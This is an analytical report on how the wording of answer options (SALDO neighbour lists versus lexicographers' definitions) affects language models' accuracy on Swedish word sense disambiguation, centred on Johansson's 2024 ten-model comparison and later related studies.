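# Related words or written definitions: how the description of answer options changes language models' accuracy on classification benchmarks

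## How a test of word meanings is put to a language model

A classification benchmark is a collection of test items, each with a fixed list of possible answers, one of them correct. The task may be to file news reports under "budget" or "protest", or to match a word in a sentence with one of its dictionary meanings. To test a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, an evaluator writes the item and the list of answers into a message, and the model replies with its choice. The evaluator can describe each answer with a few related words or with a full definition. Johansson (2024) tried both on ten models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?*, and all ten did better with definitions, by 7.5 percentage points on average.

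Word meanings are a convenient first case because lexicographers had written both kinds of description, related words and definitions, long before anyone showed them to a language model.

### Senses and sense inventories

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of a word's listed meanings applies in a given sentence. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Navigli, 2009), a survey of the field, gives the example of "bass", which means low tones in "I can hear bass sounds" and a fish in "They like grilled bass". A program chooses from a sense inventory, the fixed list of meanings that a dictionary or lexicon gives for each word.

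Dividing a word into senses is partly a matter of judgement. Navigli gives the example of "knife", which a dictionary may split into a cutting tool and a weapon even though one object can serve as both, and asks whether the blade of a machine needs a third entry. Dictionaries differ on such questions, but test designers have to fix the list of senses beforehand, because two systems that choose from different lists are not doing the same task. The list also limits how well anyone can do. Navigli reports that human annotators agree about 90% of the time on coarse senses, but only 67% to 80% of the time on senses as fine as those in WordNet, the standard English inventory.

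Once a word's senses are listed, disambiguation is ordinary classification, except that the categories change with every word instead of staying fixed, as they do when a program sorts news reports. The evaluator therefore needs a resource that describes each sense of each word, and the contents of that resource determine what the model can read.

The usual inventory for Swedish is SALDO. Borin, Lönngren and Forsberg (2017) present it in *SALDO* as a component for computer programs, unlike a traditional lexicon for human readers. It held close to 150,000 entries in January 2021, according to Borin, Forsberg and colleagues (2021) in *Swedish FrameNet++*. Each entry is one sense, described by links to other entries. One compulsory link leads to the "primary descriptor", a sense close in meaning but more central to the language, which usually means more frequent, plainer in style or simpler in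 form. Further links, to "secondary descriptors", can narrow the meaning. For example, *stenhus* (stone house) has *hus* (house) as its primary descriptor and *sten* (stone) as a secondary one.

The links are not labelled with the type of relation. *Kanot* (canoe) leads to *båt* (boat) because a canoe is a kind of boat, *balkong* (balcony) leads to *hus* (house) because a balcony is part of a house, and *kniv* (knife) leads to *skära* (cut) because a knife is for cutting. Some words even have their opposite as primary descriptor. A reader who knows Swedish can easily infer the relation, but one who does not will get little out of the entry.

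SALDO contains no definitions. In 2009, Borin and Forsberg explained in *All in the Family* that its links loosely characterize a word and are "not intended as definitions". In 2021, Borin and colleagues reported that researchers often asked for definitions, and acknowledged that the descriptors sometimes distinguish poorly between the senses of one word. This weakness matters for disambiguation because the task is to tell those senses apart.

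### One verb described in two ways

Johansson turned SALDO's links into what this report calls neighbour lists, which describe a sense with at most four linked words and no explanation. The primary descriptor comes first, then words that have the sense as their own primary descriptor, then secondary descriptors if there is room. The definitions had to come from elsewhere, and Johansson took them from SemTag, an older Swedish annotation project, because earlier work had matched its senses by hand to SALDO's for the words in one test set. The verb *öppna* (to open) has two senses in that set, and the table gives the neighbour list and definition for each, with the definitions translated and shortened.

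| Sense of *öppna* | Neighbour list | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *öppen*, *bryta*, *bryta upp*, *dekantera* (open, break, break open, decant) | To bring into an open or more open position; of something that bars the way, sometimes unstated; also with a view to the space inside or the person one lets in |
| 2 | *starta*, *öppnande*, *verksamhet* (start, opening, activity) | To make available for use by a larger group of people; of an establishment or the like, sometimes unstated; also to set up a business, or to begin some activity |

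In this example's passage, a man tells someone called Söderberg that he had better open up, and Söderberg wishes he could shrink until he disappeared. The passage never mentions what Söderberg is supposed to open. Most readers will imagine a door and pick the first sense.

A model given the neighbour lists has to reach the correct answer from "break" and "decant", neither of which has much to do with doors, and from a second list that is only loosely related to shops and meetings. The definitions of both senses allow for an unstated object, so that detail alone does not distinguish them, but the first also mentions a person on the other side waiting for entry. Because the definitions contain facts about the verb that the lists lack, a higher score with definitions could come from those facts, from the fuller wording, or from both.

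Both kinds of description have long been used in word sense disambiguation. In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed disambiguating words by counting the words that their dictionary definitions share. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, explains a later variant, which compares each definition with the sentence itself, using the example "I inserted the key and locked the door". WordNet's definition of a key as a metal device overlaps with that sentence in three places ("inserted" once, "lock" twice), while the definitions of a key as a crucial explanation and as the pitch of a voice do not overlap with it. Lesk's original method got 50% to 70% right, depending on the word, but it was so sensitive to phrasing that one missing word in a definition could reverse the outcome. Graph methods instead used the links between words. One of them connects the candidate senses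 of all the words in a text and keeps, for each word, the sense that ranks highest in the resulting network. Banerjee and Pedersen combined the two ideas in 2003 by adding the definitions of linked senses to each definition, which raised accuracy from 18.3% to 34.6%. In the most extensive recent evaluation Navigli describes, language models choose among WordNet definitions.

Lesk's program could only match strings of letters. A language model can also use what it has learned about the words, so it may be able to work out a definition from a list of related words on its own. Experiments are needed to determine how well it can do this.

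### The four parts of the prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. Johansson's prompts have four parts:

1. a description of the task, which is to pick one sense from a list;
2. a worked example with its answer;
3. the list of senses for the word in question;
4. the passage, normally five sentences, with asterisks around the word.

The model has to end its reply with the number of a sense, or with 0 if none of them fits.

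The neighbour-list and definition versions differ in the third part. The passage, the word and the number of senses stay the same. The worked example has to change along with the list, because it shows the model what a list looks like. It uses the sentence "The band played rock" and the noun *rock*, which *A Simple and Efficient Method to Generate Word Sense Representations* (Nieto Piña and Johansson, 2014) glosses as either "coat" or "rock music". In the neighbour version, the first sense appears as three words for kinds of coat and the second as "music", "hard rock" and "indie rock". In the definition version, the first appears as an outer garment with sleeves that reaches roughly to the knee, and the second as simple, melodic music in a strongly marked 4/4 time.

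The task description is a bigger problem, because the two prompts in Johansson's appendix ask for different things. With the neighbour prompt, the model must first write definitions of the senses, then explain how the passage relates to one of them, and then answer. With the definition prompt, it starts with the explanation. Johansson also treats writing definitions first as a separate technique, which he tested on four models and scored separately, so the appendix may show the prompt for that technique. If it instead shows the prompt from the main comparison, the models given neighbour lists had an extra task, and the experiment changed the instructions as well as the descriptions.

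### From answers to a score

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model chooses the same answer as the human annotators. When a test covers several words, the micro-average is the share of all sentences, pooled across words, that the model got right. The macro-average is the mean of the accuracies for each word, so each word counts equally however many sentences it has.

Johansson uses the macro-average for the main test set, which comes from the Swedish part of SENSEVAL-2, a 2001 competition for disambiguation systems. Its 1,366 test sentences are spread very unevenly over 37 words, with 148 for *gälla* (to apply, to concern) and 11 for *fylla* (to fill). One more correct answer on *fylla* therefore raises the macro-average about thirteen times as much as one more on *gälla*. The choice of average can still make little difference to the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic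 released in 2024, had a macro-average of 85.5% with definitions, and its results for the individual words add up to 1,155 correct sentences, a micro-average of 84.6%. Johansson reports the micro-average for a second, larger test set, Eukalyptus, which has 12,434 instances from running text.

Accuracy figures also need baselines for comparison. The random baseline is the average score from picking blindly from each list. It is 34.9% on the 37 words, and would be 50% if every word had two senses. The first-sense baseline always picks the sense that comes first in SALDO. SALDO does not sort senses by frequency, but common ones often come early, so this roughly imitates always guessing the most common meaning. It scores 49.5% on the 37 words, but accuracy varies widely between them. The first sense is right in 18 out of 25 sentences for *öppna*, and in 5 out of 44 for *handla* (to act, to shop).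 On Eukalyptus, the first-sense baseline scores 65.8%.

Many serious systems have done little or no better than such crude guessing. In the English all-words task of the 2004 competition, Navigli reports, the best system scored 65.1%, while always choosing the first sense scored between 60.9% and 62.4%. The highest possible score on both Swedish test sets is 99.2%, because the software that lists the senses occasionally leaves out the correct one.

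The older way to score well was supervised training, in which a program learns from labelled sentences for each word before the test. Johansson's supervised systems were trained on 7,790 such sentences. The language models received none and had no additional training. This is roughly zero-shot use, which means giving a model a task without labelled examples of it, though strictly it is one-shot because the prompt contains the *rock* example. That example shows the format of an answer but gives no information about *öppna* or *handla*. For those words, the list of senses is the model's only source of information about which distinction the annotators had in mind, so there is good reason to expect its wording to matter.

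Elicitation is an evaluator's choice of prompt, tools and settings to draw out what a model can do, and it includes how the senses are described. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.8% with neighbour lists and 85.5% with definitions. The lower score is the better guide for somebody who has only SALDO to work with, and so has no definitions to give the model. The higher score is closer to what the model is capable of, though a third prompt might do better still. Since a score depends on both the model and the prompt, neither figure is simply the model's accuracy at Swedish disambiguation. If one model is given definitions and another neighbour lists, the gap between their scores may have little to do with which of them knows more Swedish.

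## Ten models tested with related words and with definitions

Johansson avoided that problem by testing every model with both kinds of description on the same 1,366 sentences. OpenAI made four of the ten models, Meta three, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere one each. Newer models have replaced all ten since the paper came out in October 2024, so its result is about the language models of that year.

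Passages longer than five sentences cost more and took more time, but made no real difference to the scores. The 37 words are 20 nouns and 17 verbs and adjectives, and most are as common as *barn* (child), *vatten* (water) and *höra* (to hear). Johansson had little choice of words, because nobody had matched SemTag's senses to SALDO's for any others.

### Scores with each kind of description

The table gives each model's macro-average over the 37 words. The definition gain is the accuracy with definitions minus the accuracy with neighbour lists, in percentage points. The number at the end of a Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns.

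| Model | Neighbour lists | Definitions | Definition gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 85.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 84.9% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 81.8% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5% | 80.5% | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.9% | 76.7% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.0% | 73.7% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.6% | 72.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.6% | 55.1% | 8.5 |
| Command R+ | 43.1% | 52.7% | 9.6 |
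| Llama 3 8B | 36.3% | 52.2% | 15.9 |

The mean gain is 7.5 points. Eight of the ten gains lie between 5 and 10 points, so the average does not depend on one or two models. Without Llama 3 8B, which gained far more than any other model, the mean would still be 6.6 points. The definitions reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate from 22.2% to 14.5%, removing about a third of its mistakes.

With neighbour lists, Llama 3 8B scored barely above the 34.9% expected from random guessing. An evaluator who had only that score would reasonably conclude that the model could not do the task. With definitions it scored 52.2%, which shows that it could do some of the task, though this is only 2.7 points better than always choosing the first sense in SALDO.

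Gemini 1.5 Pro is at the other extreme, with almost no gap in accuracy between the two types of description. It was level with Llama 3.1 405B when given neighbour lists, but 8.1 points behind it when given definitions. Johansson notes that the gap varies from model to model but does not explain why it was so small for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Several models given definitions did as well as or better than more capable models given neighbour lists. GPT-4o mini with definitions scored 72.7%, about the same as the far more capable Llama 3.1 405B with neighbour lists. Llama 3 70B with definitions beat GPT-4 Turbo with neighbour lists by 2.2 points.

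### Conclusions that change with the description

The top-scoring model on Swedish word meanings depended on how the answer options were described. GPT-4o came first with neighbour lists, 1.4 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude came first with definitions, by 0.6 points.

Lower in the ranking, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fifth place to third when definitions replaced neighbour lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from fourth to sixth. Gemini was 3.1 points ahead of Llama 3 70B with neighbour lists and 3.0 points behind it with definitions, a wider reversal than the one between the two leaders. Most of the order held, however: in 41 of the 45 pairs of models, the same model scored higher with either description, and the last four places did not change.

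The comparison with older methods is more sensitive. Besides the first-sense baseline, Johansson ran three systems that rely on SALDO's links and two that learn from labelled sentences. Of the first three, Personalized PageRank ranks the senses by running an algorithm over SALDO's network. *Combining Relational and Distributional Knowledge for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Johansson and Nieto Piña, 2015) introduced the second, the sense-vector system, which represents words and senses as points in one space, with related ones close together, and picks the sense that best fits the surrounding words. The third uses BERT, an older kind of language model, to suggest replacements for the ambiguous word, and compares them with each sense's neighbours in SALDO.

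The other two are classifiers that learn each of the 37 words separately, from an average of about 210 labelled sentences per word. The simpler one is a bag-of-words method, which uses only which words occur in the passage and ignores their order. The other starts from BERT's numerical representation of the ambiguous word in its sentence.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Language models above it with neighbour lists | Language models above it with definitions |
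|---|---|---|---|
| First sense | 49.5% | 7 | 10 |
| Personalized PageRank | 49.7% | 7 | 10 |
| Sense vectors | 49.8% | 7 | 10 |
| BERT substitutes | 66.8% | 7 | 7 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 80.8% | 0 | 3 |
| BERT classifier | 93.1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, Command R+ and Llama 3 8B scored below the first-sense baseline with neighbour lists and above it with definitions. Among the higher-scoring models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B beat the bag-of-words classifier only with definitions. GPT-4 Turbo fell 0.3 points short of the classifier.

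With neighbour lists, none of the 2024 language models Johansson tested matched a support vector machine, a type of classifier, that ignores word order. A University of Maryland team had entered it in the original competition in 2001. With definitions, the three best models matched it without seeing any of its training sentences.

That threshold is best treated as approximate. Nieto Piña and Johansson (2016), in *Benchmarking word sense disambiguation systems for Swedish*, trained a similar classifier on an earlier version of the data with 33 words, and it scored 77.9%. GPT-4o scored 79.2% with neighbour lists on the 37 words, which is between 77.9% and the later classifier's 80.8%. The two versions contain different sentences, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o would have beaten the classifier on the earlier one, but it does show that moving the threshold by a few points can change whether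 GPT-4o passes it.

Two of Johansson's conclusions hold with either description. Most of the language models beat the systems that use SALDO's links, and none matched the BERT classifier. The best language model was 13.9 points behind the BERT classifier with neighbour lists, but only 7.6 points behind with definitions.

The fairer description to use depends on which system the language models are compared with. The link-based systems have no definitions to work from, so the models should be tested with related words when measuring how much they improve on those systems. With related words, the best model leads the best link-based system by 12.4 points. The lead is 18.7 points with definitions, but part of it comes from the work of the lexicographers who wrote them. A fair comparison with the classifiers is harder, because their few hundred labelled sentences are a different kind of help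 from either description.

### Words that Claude still got wrong

The only word-by-word results Johansson gives are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with definitions, so readers cannot tell which words gained the most from definitions, or whether a few words account for most of the gain. The results do show for which words definitions were not enough.

Claude got every sentence right for eight of the 37 words. Two of these, *fylla* (to fill) and *makt* (power), don't test whether a model can tell senses apart, because the first sense in SALDO is correct in every sentence. The other six include *handla* and *betydelse* (meaning, importance), where always choosing the first sense does very badly.

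The BERT classifier did better than Claude on 21 words, worse on seven, and the same on nine. More than half of its overall lead comes from just four words:

| Word | Test sentences | First sense correct | Claude correct | BERT classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ledning* (management; wire) | 16 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| *program* (programme) | 24 | 12 | 13 | 24 |
| *känsla* (feeling) | 25 | 17 | 16 | 24 |
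| *stark* (strong) | 62 | 26 | 37 | 52 |

For *ledning* and *känsla*, Claude would have done better by always choosing the first sense. Careless labeling is unlikely to explain these failures. A classifier learned to get all 40 sentences right, which would have been very unlikely if the annotators had applied the senses of *ledning* and *program* inconsistently.

So the annotators did draw a regular distinction, and labelled sentences conveyed it better than the definitions did. Perhaps the definitions of these words are vague about that distinction, or perhaps Claude relied on its own understanding of the words and made too little use of the definitions. We can't tell which from the scores alone. A definition helps only to the extent that it matches how the annotators labelled the sentences. For most of the 37 words the match seems to have been good, which the history of the test set helps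 to explain.

### Definitions from the makers of the test

Kokkinakis, Järborg and Cederholm explain in *SENSEVAL-2* that two professional lexicographers and a trained doctoral student labelled the sentences for the 2001 test, using a program that connected the text collection with a dictionary of 65,000 entries. The annotators agreed more than 95% of the time, far more often than is usual for fine-grained senses. The organisers then discarded the uncertain cases and extended or modified the dictionary's descriptions of the test words before releasing the data.

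In *Swedish SENSEVAL, a Developer's Perspective*, Kokkinakis, Järborg and Cederholm add that the labelling gave them a chance to revise the senses, which they did by adding subsenses and rewording definitions. One aim of SemTag, the larger annotation project behind the test, was to make the dictionary's definitions fit real usage better.

Johansson's definitions probably include these revisions. If so, the models were given descriptions that lexicographers had adjusted while looking at the same collection of sentences. The definitions do not reveal the answer for any particular sentence, but they may well state the rule that the annotators followed. The neighbour lists have no such connection with the test, because they come from a lexicon with its own divisions between senses.

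The gain from definitions is therefore good evidence that a model does better with the annotators' own rules than with a few related words, but weaker evidence that a full sentence describes an option better than a list does, because the lists never went through the same revision. A fairer comparison of sentences and lists would use definitions written by someone who had seen only SALDO's links. Johansson tried something close to this with definitions written by GPT-4o, which helped less than the lexicographers' did.

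The matching of senses between the two resources may also favour the definitions. If Nieto Piña and Johansson matched a SemTag sense to the wrong SALDO sense, the SemTag definition would still fit the sentences labelled with that sense, so a model that reads the definition could still choose correctly. But the neighbour list would describe a different meaning, so a model that understood the list correctly would be marked wrong. Nobody has published an error rate for the matching, so it is unclear how often this happened.

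The matching took considerable work because the two resources divide words into senses very differently. The original test words averaged 3.5 senses and 7.6 subsenses each. *Öppna* had four senses and 16 subsenses, but it has only two senses in Johansson's prompt. Three of the original 40 words, *betyda* (to mean), *följa* (to follow) and *växa* (to grow), dropped out because only one SALDO sense remained. Borin, Nieto Piña and Johansson attribute SALDO's broad senses, in *Here be dragons?*, to a Swedish tradition of "lumping" meanings together, whereas English dictionaries tend to split them.

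The definitions are probably more detailed because the senses are broad. Those for *öppna* read like descriptions of several subsenses joined by semicolons. The first has more than 25 words, many of them in abbreviated dictionary Swedish, while the neighbour list for the same sense has four entries. A model given the definition can match the sentence it is classifying to one of several typical uses.

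The annotators of Eukalyptus, Johansson's other test set, worked directly with SALDO's senses. Four models were tested on it with neighbour lists and scored 6 to 10 points higher than on the 37 words. GPT-4o, for example, reached 85.2%. Neighbour lists may work better when they describe the senses the annotators used. But the first-sense baseline is also 16 points higher on Eukalyptus, and the scores there are micro-averages, so easier material could explain the difference just as well. Eukalyptus has no definitions by human lexicographers, so we can't measure whether models would gain from them there.

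Definitions may add less than 7.5 points on ordinary text. The organisers of the 2001 test chose frequent words with several meanings. In Nieto Piña and Johansson's earlier comparison, always choosing the first sense was right 50.8% of the time on this material, but between 67.9% and 77.2% of the time on blogs, novels, Wikipedia and European Parliament debates. When the most common meaning is right that often, a model can do well even with a poor description.

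### What four words leave out

The neighbour lists could also have been richer, because Johansson allowed only four words per sense and SALDO often links a sense to many more.

*Bröd* (bread) illustrates the loss well, although it is not one of the 37 words. Its primary descriptor is *mat* (food) and its secondary descriptor is *mjöl* (flour). Many other entries have *bröd* as their own primary descriptor, mostly kinds of bread such as *rågbröd* (rye bread) and shapes such as *limpa* (loaf). Under Johansson's rule, "food" would come first, three of these entries would fill the remaining places, and "flour" would not appear. In their 2015 sense-vector system, by contrast, Johansson and Nieto Piña used all the entries that point to a sense in this way, if they were the same part of speech.

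The four words are not always helpful either. For *ämne* in the sense of "substance", Johansson's list is *vad* (what), *metall* (metal), *gift* (poison) and *ämnesnamn* (name of a substance). The primary descriptor, "what", narrows down the meaning very little.

*Gift* is itself ambiguous, since it can mean "poison" or "married" in Swedish. SALDO links to the right sense, but Johansson's prompts contain only the written form, so the model has to work out what the description means before using it to disambiguate the passage. Most readers will see from "metal" that *gift* means poison here, but a weaker model, or one with little Swedish, may find it harder.

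A longer list with the senses marked might therefore have narrowed the gap, but Johansson did not vary the length, so the size of the effect is unknown. For some senses, the list could not have been longer. The second sense of *öppna* has only three words in its list. Because the rule fills any free place with secondary descriptors, SALDO must have no more direct neighbours for that sense. In such cases, someone would have to write a new description to make up for the shortage.

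### Uncertainty about the prompts

Johansson's appendix contains only one neighbour prompt, which asks for definitions first, and it is unclear whether this is the ordinary prompt or the one for the separate step-by-step technique. The two techniques have different scores, so there must have been two prompts. His remarks on cost suggest that the appendix shows the step-by-step one. He says that neighbour prompts were somewhat cheaper than prompts with definitions, and that step-by-step prompts were more expensive. Providers charge for the text a model writes as well as the text it reads, so a prompt that asked for a set of definitions and then an explanation would probably not be cheaper.

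If so, the wording of the prompt behind the neighbour-list scores is missing, and it matters whether that prompt asked for an explanation. If it asked for the answer alone, the definition scores would include some benefit from the written explanation that the definition prompt requires. This benefit could be substantial for some models. Johansson tested the step-by-step technique on four models, and its effect on accuracy with neighbour lists ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 6.3.

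If the printed prompt was the ordinary one after all, the bias would probably run the other way for the weaker models, which would have done worse with the neighbour lists despite extra help. The code would show which reading is right, but in September 2025 Johansson's list of publications had no link to code for this paper, though it did for some earlier ones.

In the printed neighbour prompt, the model has to write definitions and an explanation, but the answer in the worked example is just "2". Some models may have followed the instructions and others the example. Johansson does not publish the replies, so readers cannot count how many did each.

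The replies would also show how often a model answered 0, meaning that no sense fits. This answer is nearly always wrong, but the mistake is easy to make when the options are "break, decant" and "start, activity" and the passage is about a man at a door. Some of the gain from definitions may come from models that understood the passage but did not recognise its meaning in the list of related words. A model could also lose points by putting anything besides the number on its last line. Either error might help explain why Llama 3 8B scored so close to blind guessing.

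Finally, Johansson used one wording for each kind of description and reports a single score for each model, with no repeated runs and no margin of error. All ten models gained, which is unlikely to be chance even though they answered the same questions and so are not independent trials. The small differences are less certain, because one answer on a sentence with *fylla* changes the macro-average by a quarter of a point. Three different answers on that verb would be enough to erase Claude's lead over GPT-4o with definitions, or Gemini's entire gain.

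Repeating the runs would not have cost much. At Johansson's prices, running the 1,366 sentences once with definitions cost about seven dollars for GPT-4 Turbo, the most expensive model on his price list, and about fifty cents for Llama 3 70B.

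## Other studies of word meanings, and where scores stand now

No study since October 2024 appears to compare related words with definitions as descriptions of the same senses, or to rank synonyms, broader terms, example sentences and definitions against one another. The Swedish finding therefore still rests on a single experiment, although testing newer models or another language in the same way would take about as little work.

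Researchers have since published many other studies of language models and word meanings. Most include dictionary definitions in every test and vary something else, such as the instructions or the model's training. These studies can't show what the definitions contribute because they include no test without definitions. A few still help in judging how far to trust Johansson's result.

### With and without a list of senses

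The study closest to Johansson's design is *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026). Its models read two sentences that contain the same word and decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Models normally get no list of senses for this task, so they have to guess how fine a distinction the annotators had in mind. In one example, the annotators treat two uses of "club" as the same because both refer to an organised group, but the model separates a social or sporting club from a decision-making body.

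Zhou and colleagues gave six open models the same pairs of sentences with and without a list of candidate senses. They also varied whether the model had to explain its reasoning before answering. One set of pairs uses broad senses of 20 words, and the other uses WordNet's finer senses. The table gives the six models' average accuracy. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

| Senses | Explanation first | Without a list | With a list | Gain in points |
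|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | No | 74.9% | 81.0% | 6.1 |
| Broad | Yes | 78.5% | 84.9% | 6.4 |
| Fine | No | 67.7% | 71.9% | 4.2 |
| Fine | Yes | 66.8% | 71.4% | 4.6 |

Scores rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons for individual models. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B with an explanation, whose score on the broad senses fell from 73.0% to 61.5%. The largest gain was 16.5 points, for Llama 3 8B, which also gained most from definitions in Swedish.

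This experiment compares a list with no list, so it can't separate the effect of definitions from that of simpler descriptions. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the list both indicates how finely to divide the meanings and gives the model more information about the word. Johansson's neighbour lists already indicated how many senses there were to choose from, so his gain was in addition to any benefit from that information.

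In a second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary disambiguation on the 20 words, always with the senses listed. Asking for an explanation raised the average from 86.3% to 92.7%, almost as much as Johansson's average gain from definitions. This makes it a serious concern that Johansson's prompts may have asked for an explanation only when the options were definitions.

The benefit varied greatly between models, however. Two of the six, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, were also among Johansson's ten. An explanation added 6.8 points for the 8B model and only 0.4 for the 70B model, while definitions in Swedish added 15.9 and 6.8 points respectively. If explanations helped about as much in Swedish, more than half of each definition gain would remain after subtracting their effect. This is a rough estimate, because Llama 3 70B already scored 96.6% on the English words without explaining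 and had little room to improve.

### Different instructions, same definitions

Johansson used only one wording for each kind of description, so that study doesn't show how much scores change when only the instructions change. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, tried 20 prompt templates on six models, using a small English test set from 2007. With every template, the model receives the sentence, the word and WordNet's definitions, and has to repeat the correct definition. Some templates are commands and others are questions, and two include an instruction to rule out the wrong definitions first.

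The average score of the six models ranged from 58.6% with the worst templates to 63.9% with the best. (These are F1 scores, which equal accuracy when a system answers every item.) The range was 66.8% to 72.1% for GPT-4o, 64.6% to 71.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 31.2% to 52.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

The gap between the best and worst of 20 templates is larger than the gap to expect between two chosen at random. For GPT-4o, 18 of the 20 scores lie within 2.4 points of one another. Definitions raised its Swedish score by 5.7 points, more than an ordinary change of instructions would be likely to. For a very small model, a change of instructions could easily produce a gain of that size.

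Three of the templates include an instruction to think of synonyms before choosing. They produced three of the four lowest averages, but this is weak evidence about synonyms as descriptions of senses, because the options were still definitions. The templates also limited the output to the chosen definition, so the model could not write the synonyms down.

Meconi and colleagues also shuffled the order of the definitions. WordNet usually puts common senses first, so a model that tends to pick the first option gets some answers right regardless of what the definitions say. Shuffling lowered the average score of 16 models from 76.5% to 74.7%. GPT-4o lost one point, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from 56.3% to 40.4%.

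### Explaining a meaning and choosing it from a list

A model may understand a word in its sentence and still choose the wrong option. Meconi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain words in its own way, and an expert judged 96% of the explanations good on a sample from their main test set. On the full set, GPT-4o chose the right WordNet definition 82.3% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the expert could accept any sound explanation, while a chosen definition had to match the annotators' label. Still, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in matching a meaning to the way the dictionary divides the word into senses, which a clearer description of the options ought to make easier.

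Basile, Siciliani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, also had models write definitions and choose between them, in English, Italian, Spanish, French and German. They used one prompt for each task, and the options were always definitions. A program scored the written definitions by their similarity to the dictionary's, but these scores hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. In English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.867, although the smaller model chose the correct definition 55.9% of the time and the larger one 75.3%. The results therefore can't show how much a model benefits from seeing the definitions.

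The quality of the definitions did vary in one part of the study. The inventory, BabelNet, lacks definitions for some senses in languages other than English, so Basile and colleagues made a second version of the test that used machine translation to supply the missing ones. Llama 3.1 405B's score fell from 72.1% to 57.7% in Spanish and from 79.6% to 66.4% in German. Clumsy translations may partly explain the drops, but the second version also had more questions (1,554 instead of 1,041 in Spanish) and probably more options for some words. Scoring the original questions separately, with their original options, would have helped separate these causes.

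Navigli describes an experiment in which Yae and colleagues replaced an ambiguous word with an invented one and offered definitions of the real word's senses as options, so the model could use only the sentence and the definitions. GPT-4 got about 56% right, compared with about 70% in an ordinary test, and smaller models scored below 40%, barely better than guessing.

GPT-4 apparently benefited a lot from definitions alone, but the smaller models did not. This is surprising because the smallest model gained the most in the Swedish results. A definition may help a weak model mainly by cueing a meaning it has already partly learned, and the model has learned no meaning for an invented word.

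### Adding synonyms and example sentences

Descriptions can also include example sentences. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2024), in *Can LLMs assist with Ambiguity?*, tested this on 1,050 sentences from FEWS, an English dataset with many rare senses. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65% with a simple prompt that included definitions, 70% with a more detailed one, and 82% with one that added example sentences for the senses. The model, test sentences and definitions stayed the same, but the last prompt also had new instructions and listed the definitions twice, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the examples.

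Sumanathilaka and colleagues tested synonyms only on sentences that the models had already got wrong, 234 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 191 for GPT-4 Turbo. With synonyms added to the definitions, the models corrected 68 and 42 of these. That would raise accuracy on the full test by 6.5 and 4.0 points if the new prompt turned no right answers into wrong ones, which this test could not detect. The models corrected 57 and 54 with a prompt that had no synonyms but asked them to reason in three ways and take a majority vote. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models a second try with different instructions.

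A later study by the same researchers found that adding example sentences can lower scores. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) trained small models to reason about the senses before choosing one. (The "neighbour words" in their method are words near the ambiguous one in the sentence, not neighbours listed in a lexicon.) Training raised Gemma 3 4B from 54% to 75% and Qwen 3 4B from 61% to 74%. Adding two example sentences per sense to the prompt then lowered Gemma to 72% and Qwen to 68%.

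This is a better test of examples than the 2024 one, because the trained models and the candidate senses stayed the same. But the models were trained without examples, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. Neither study shows whether examples or synonyms could replace definitions, because both always included the definitions.

### Current scores and remaining errors

Two years ago, language models still scored well below specialised systems trained on labelled sentences. Kibria, Dipta and Adnan (2024), in *On Functional Competence of LLMs for Linguistic Disambiguation*, tested four models on standard English datasets, with definitions as the answer options. The best of them, Gemini Pro, scored 65.4% to 74.1% on five of the datasets, while ConSeC, a leading specialised system, had scored 77.4% to 85.2% on the same five.

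By September 2025 the gap had closed. The table below combines results from Meconi and colleagues with those of the small Qwen model that Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained in 2026. The main set has 4,917 words to disambiguate. The domain set, 42D, has 370 words from 42 subject areas, and the hard set, hardEN, has 476 words that earlier specialised systems all got wrong.

| System | Main set | 42D | hardEN |
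|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 76.8% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9% | 74.6% | 39.5% |
| ConSeC | 83.0% | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| ESCHER (specialised) | 81.6% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained | not reported | 78.5% | 54.2% |

Always choosing the most frequent sense scores 65.2% on the main set. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 83.2%, and the difference from ConSeC's score is not statistically significant. The hard set makes specialised systems look worse than they are, because those systems' errors determined which sentences it includes. On the rest of the main set, ConSeC scores 88.5% and GPT-4o 85.0%. On a new set of news sentences, which neither system could have seen with answers during training, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and ConSeC 82.2%.

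Training on labelled sentences still helps language models substantially. Basile and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than a million examples, and it reached 86.5% in English, compared with 80.4% for Llama 3.1 405B without this training. Both figures include words with only one listed sense, which automatically count as correct.

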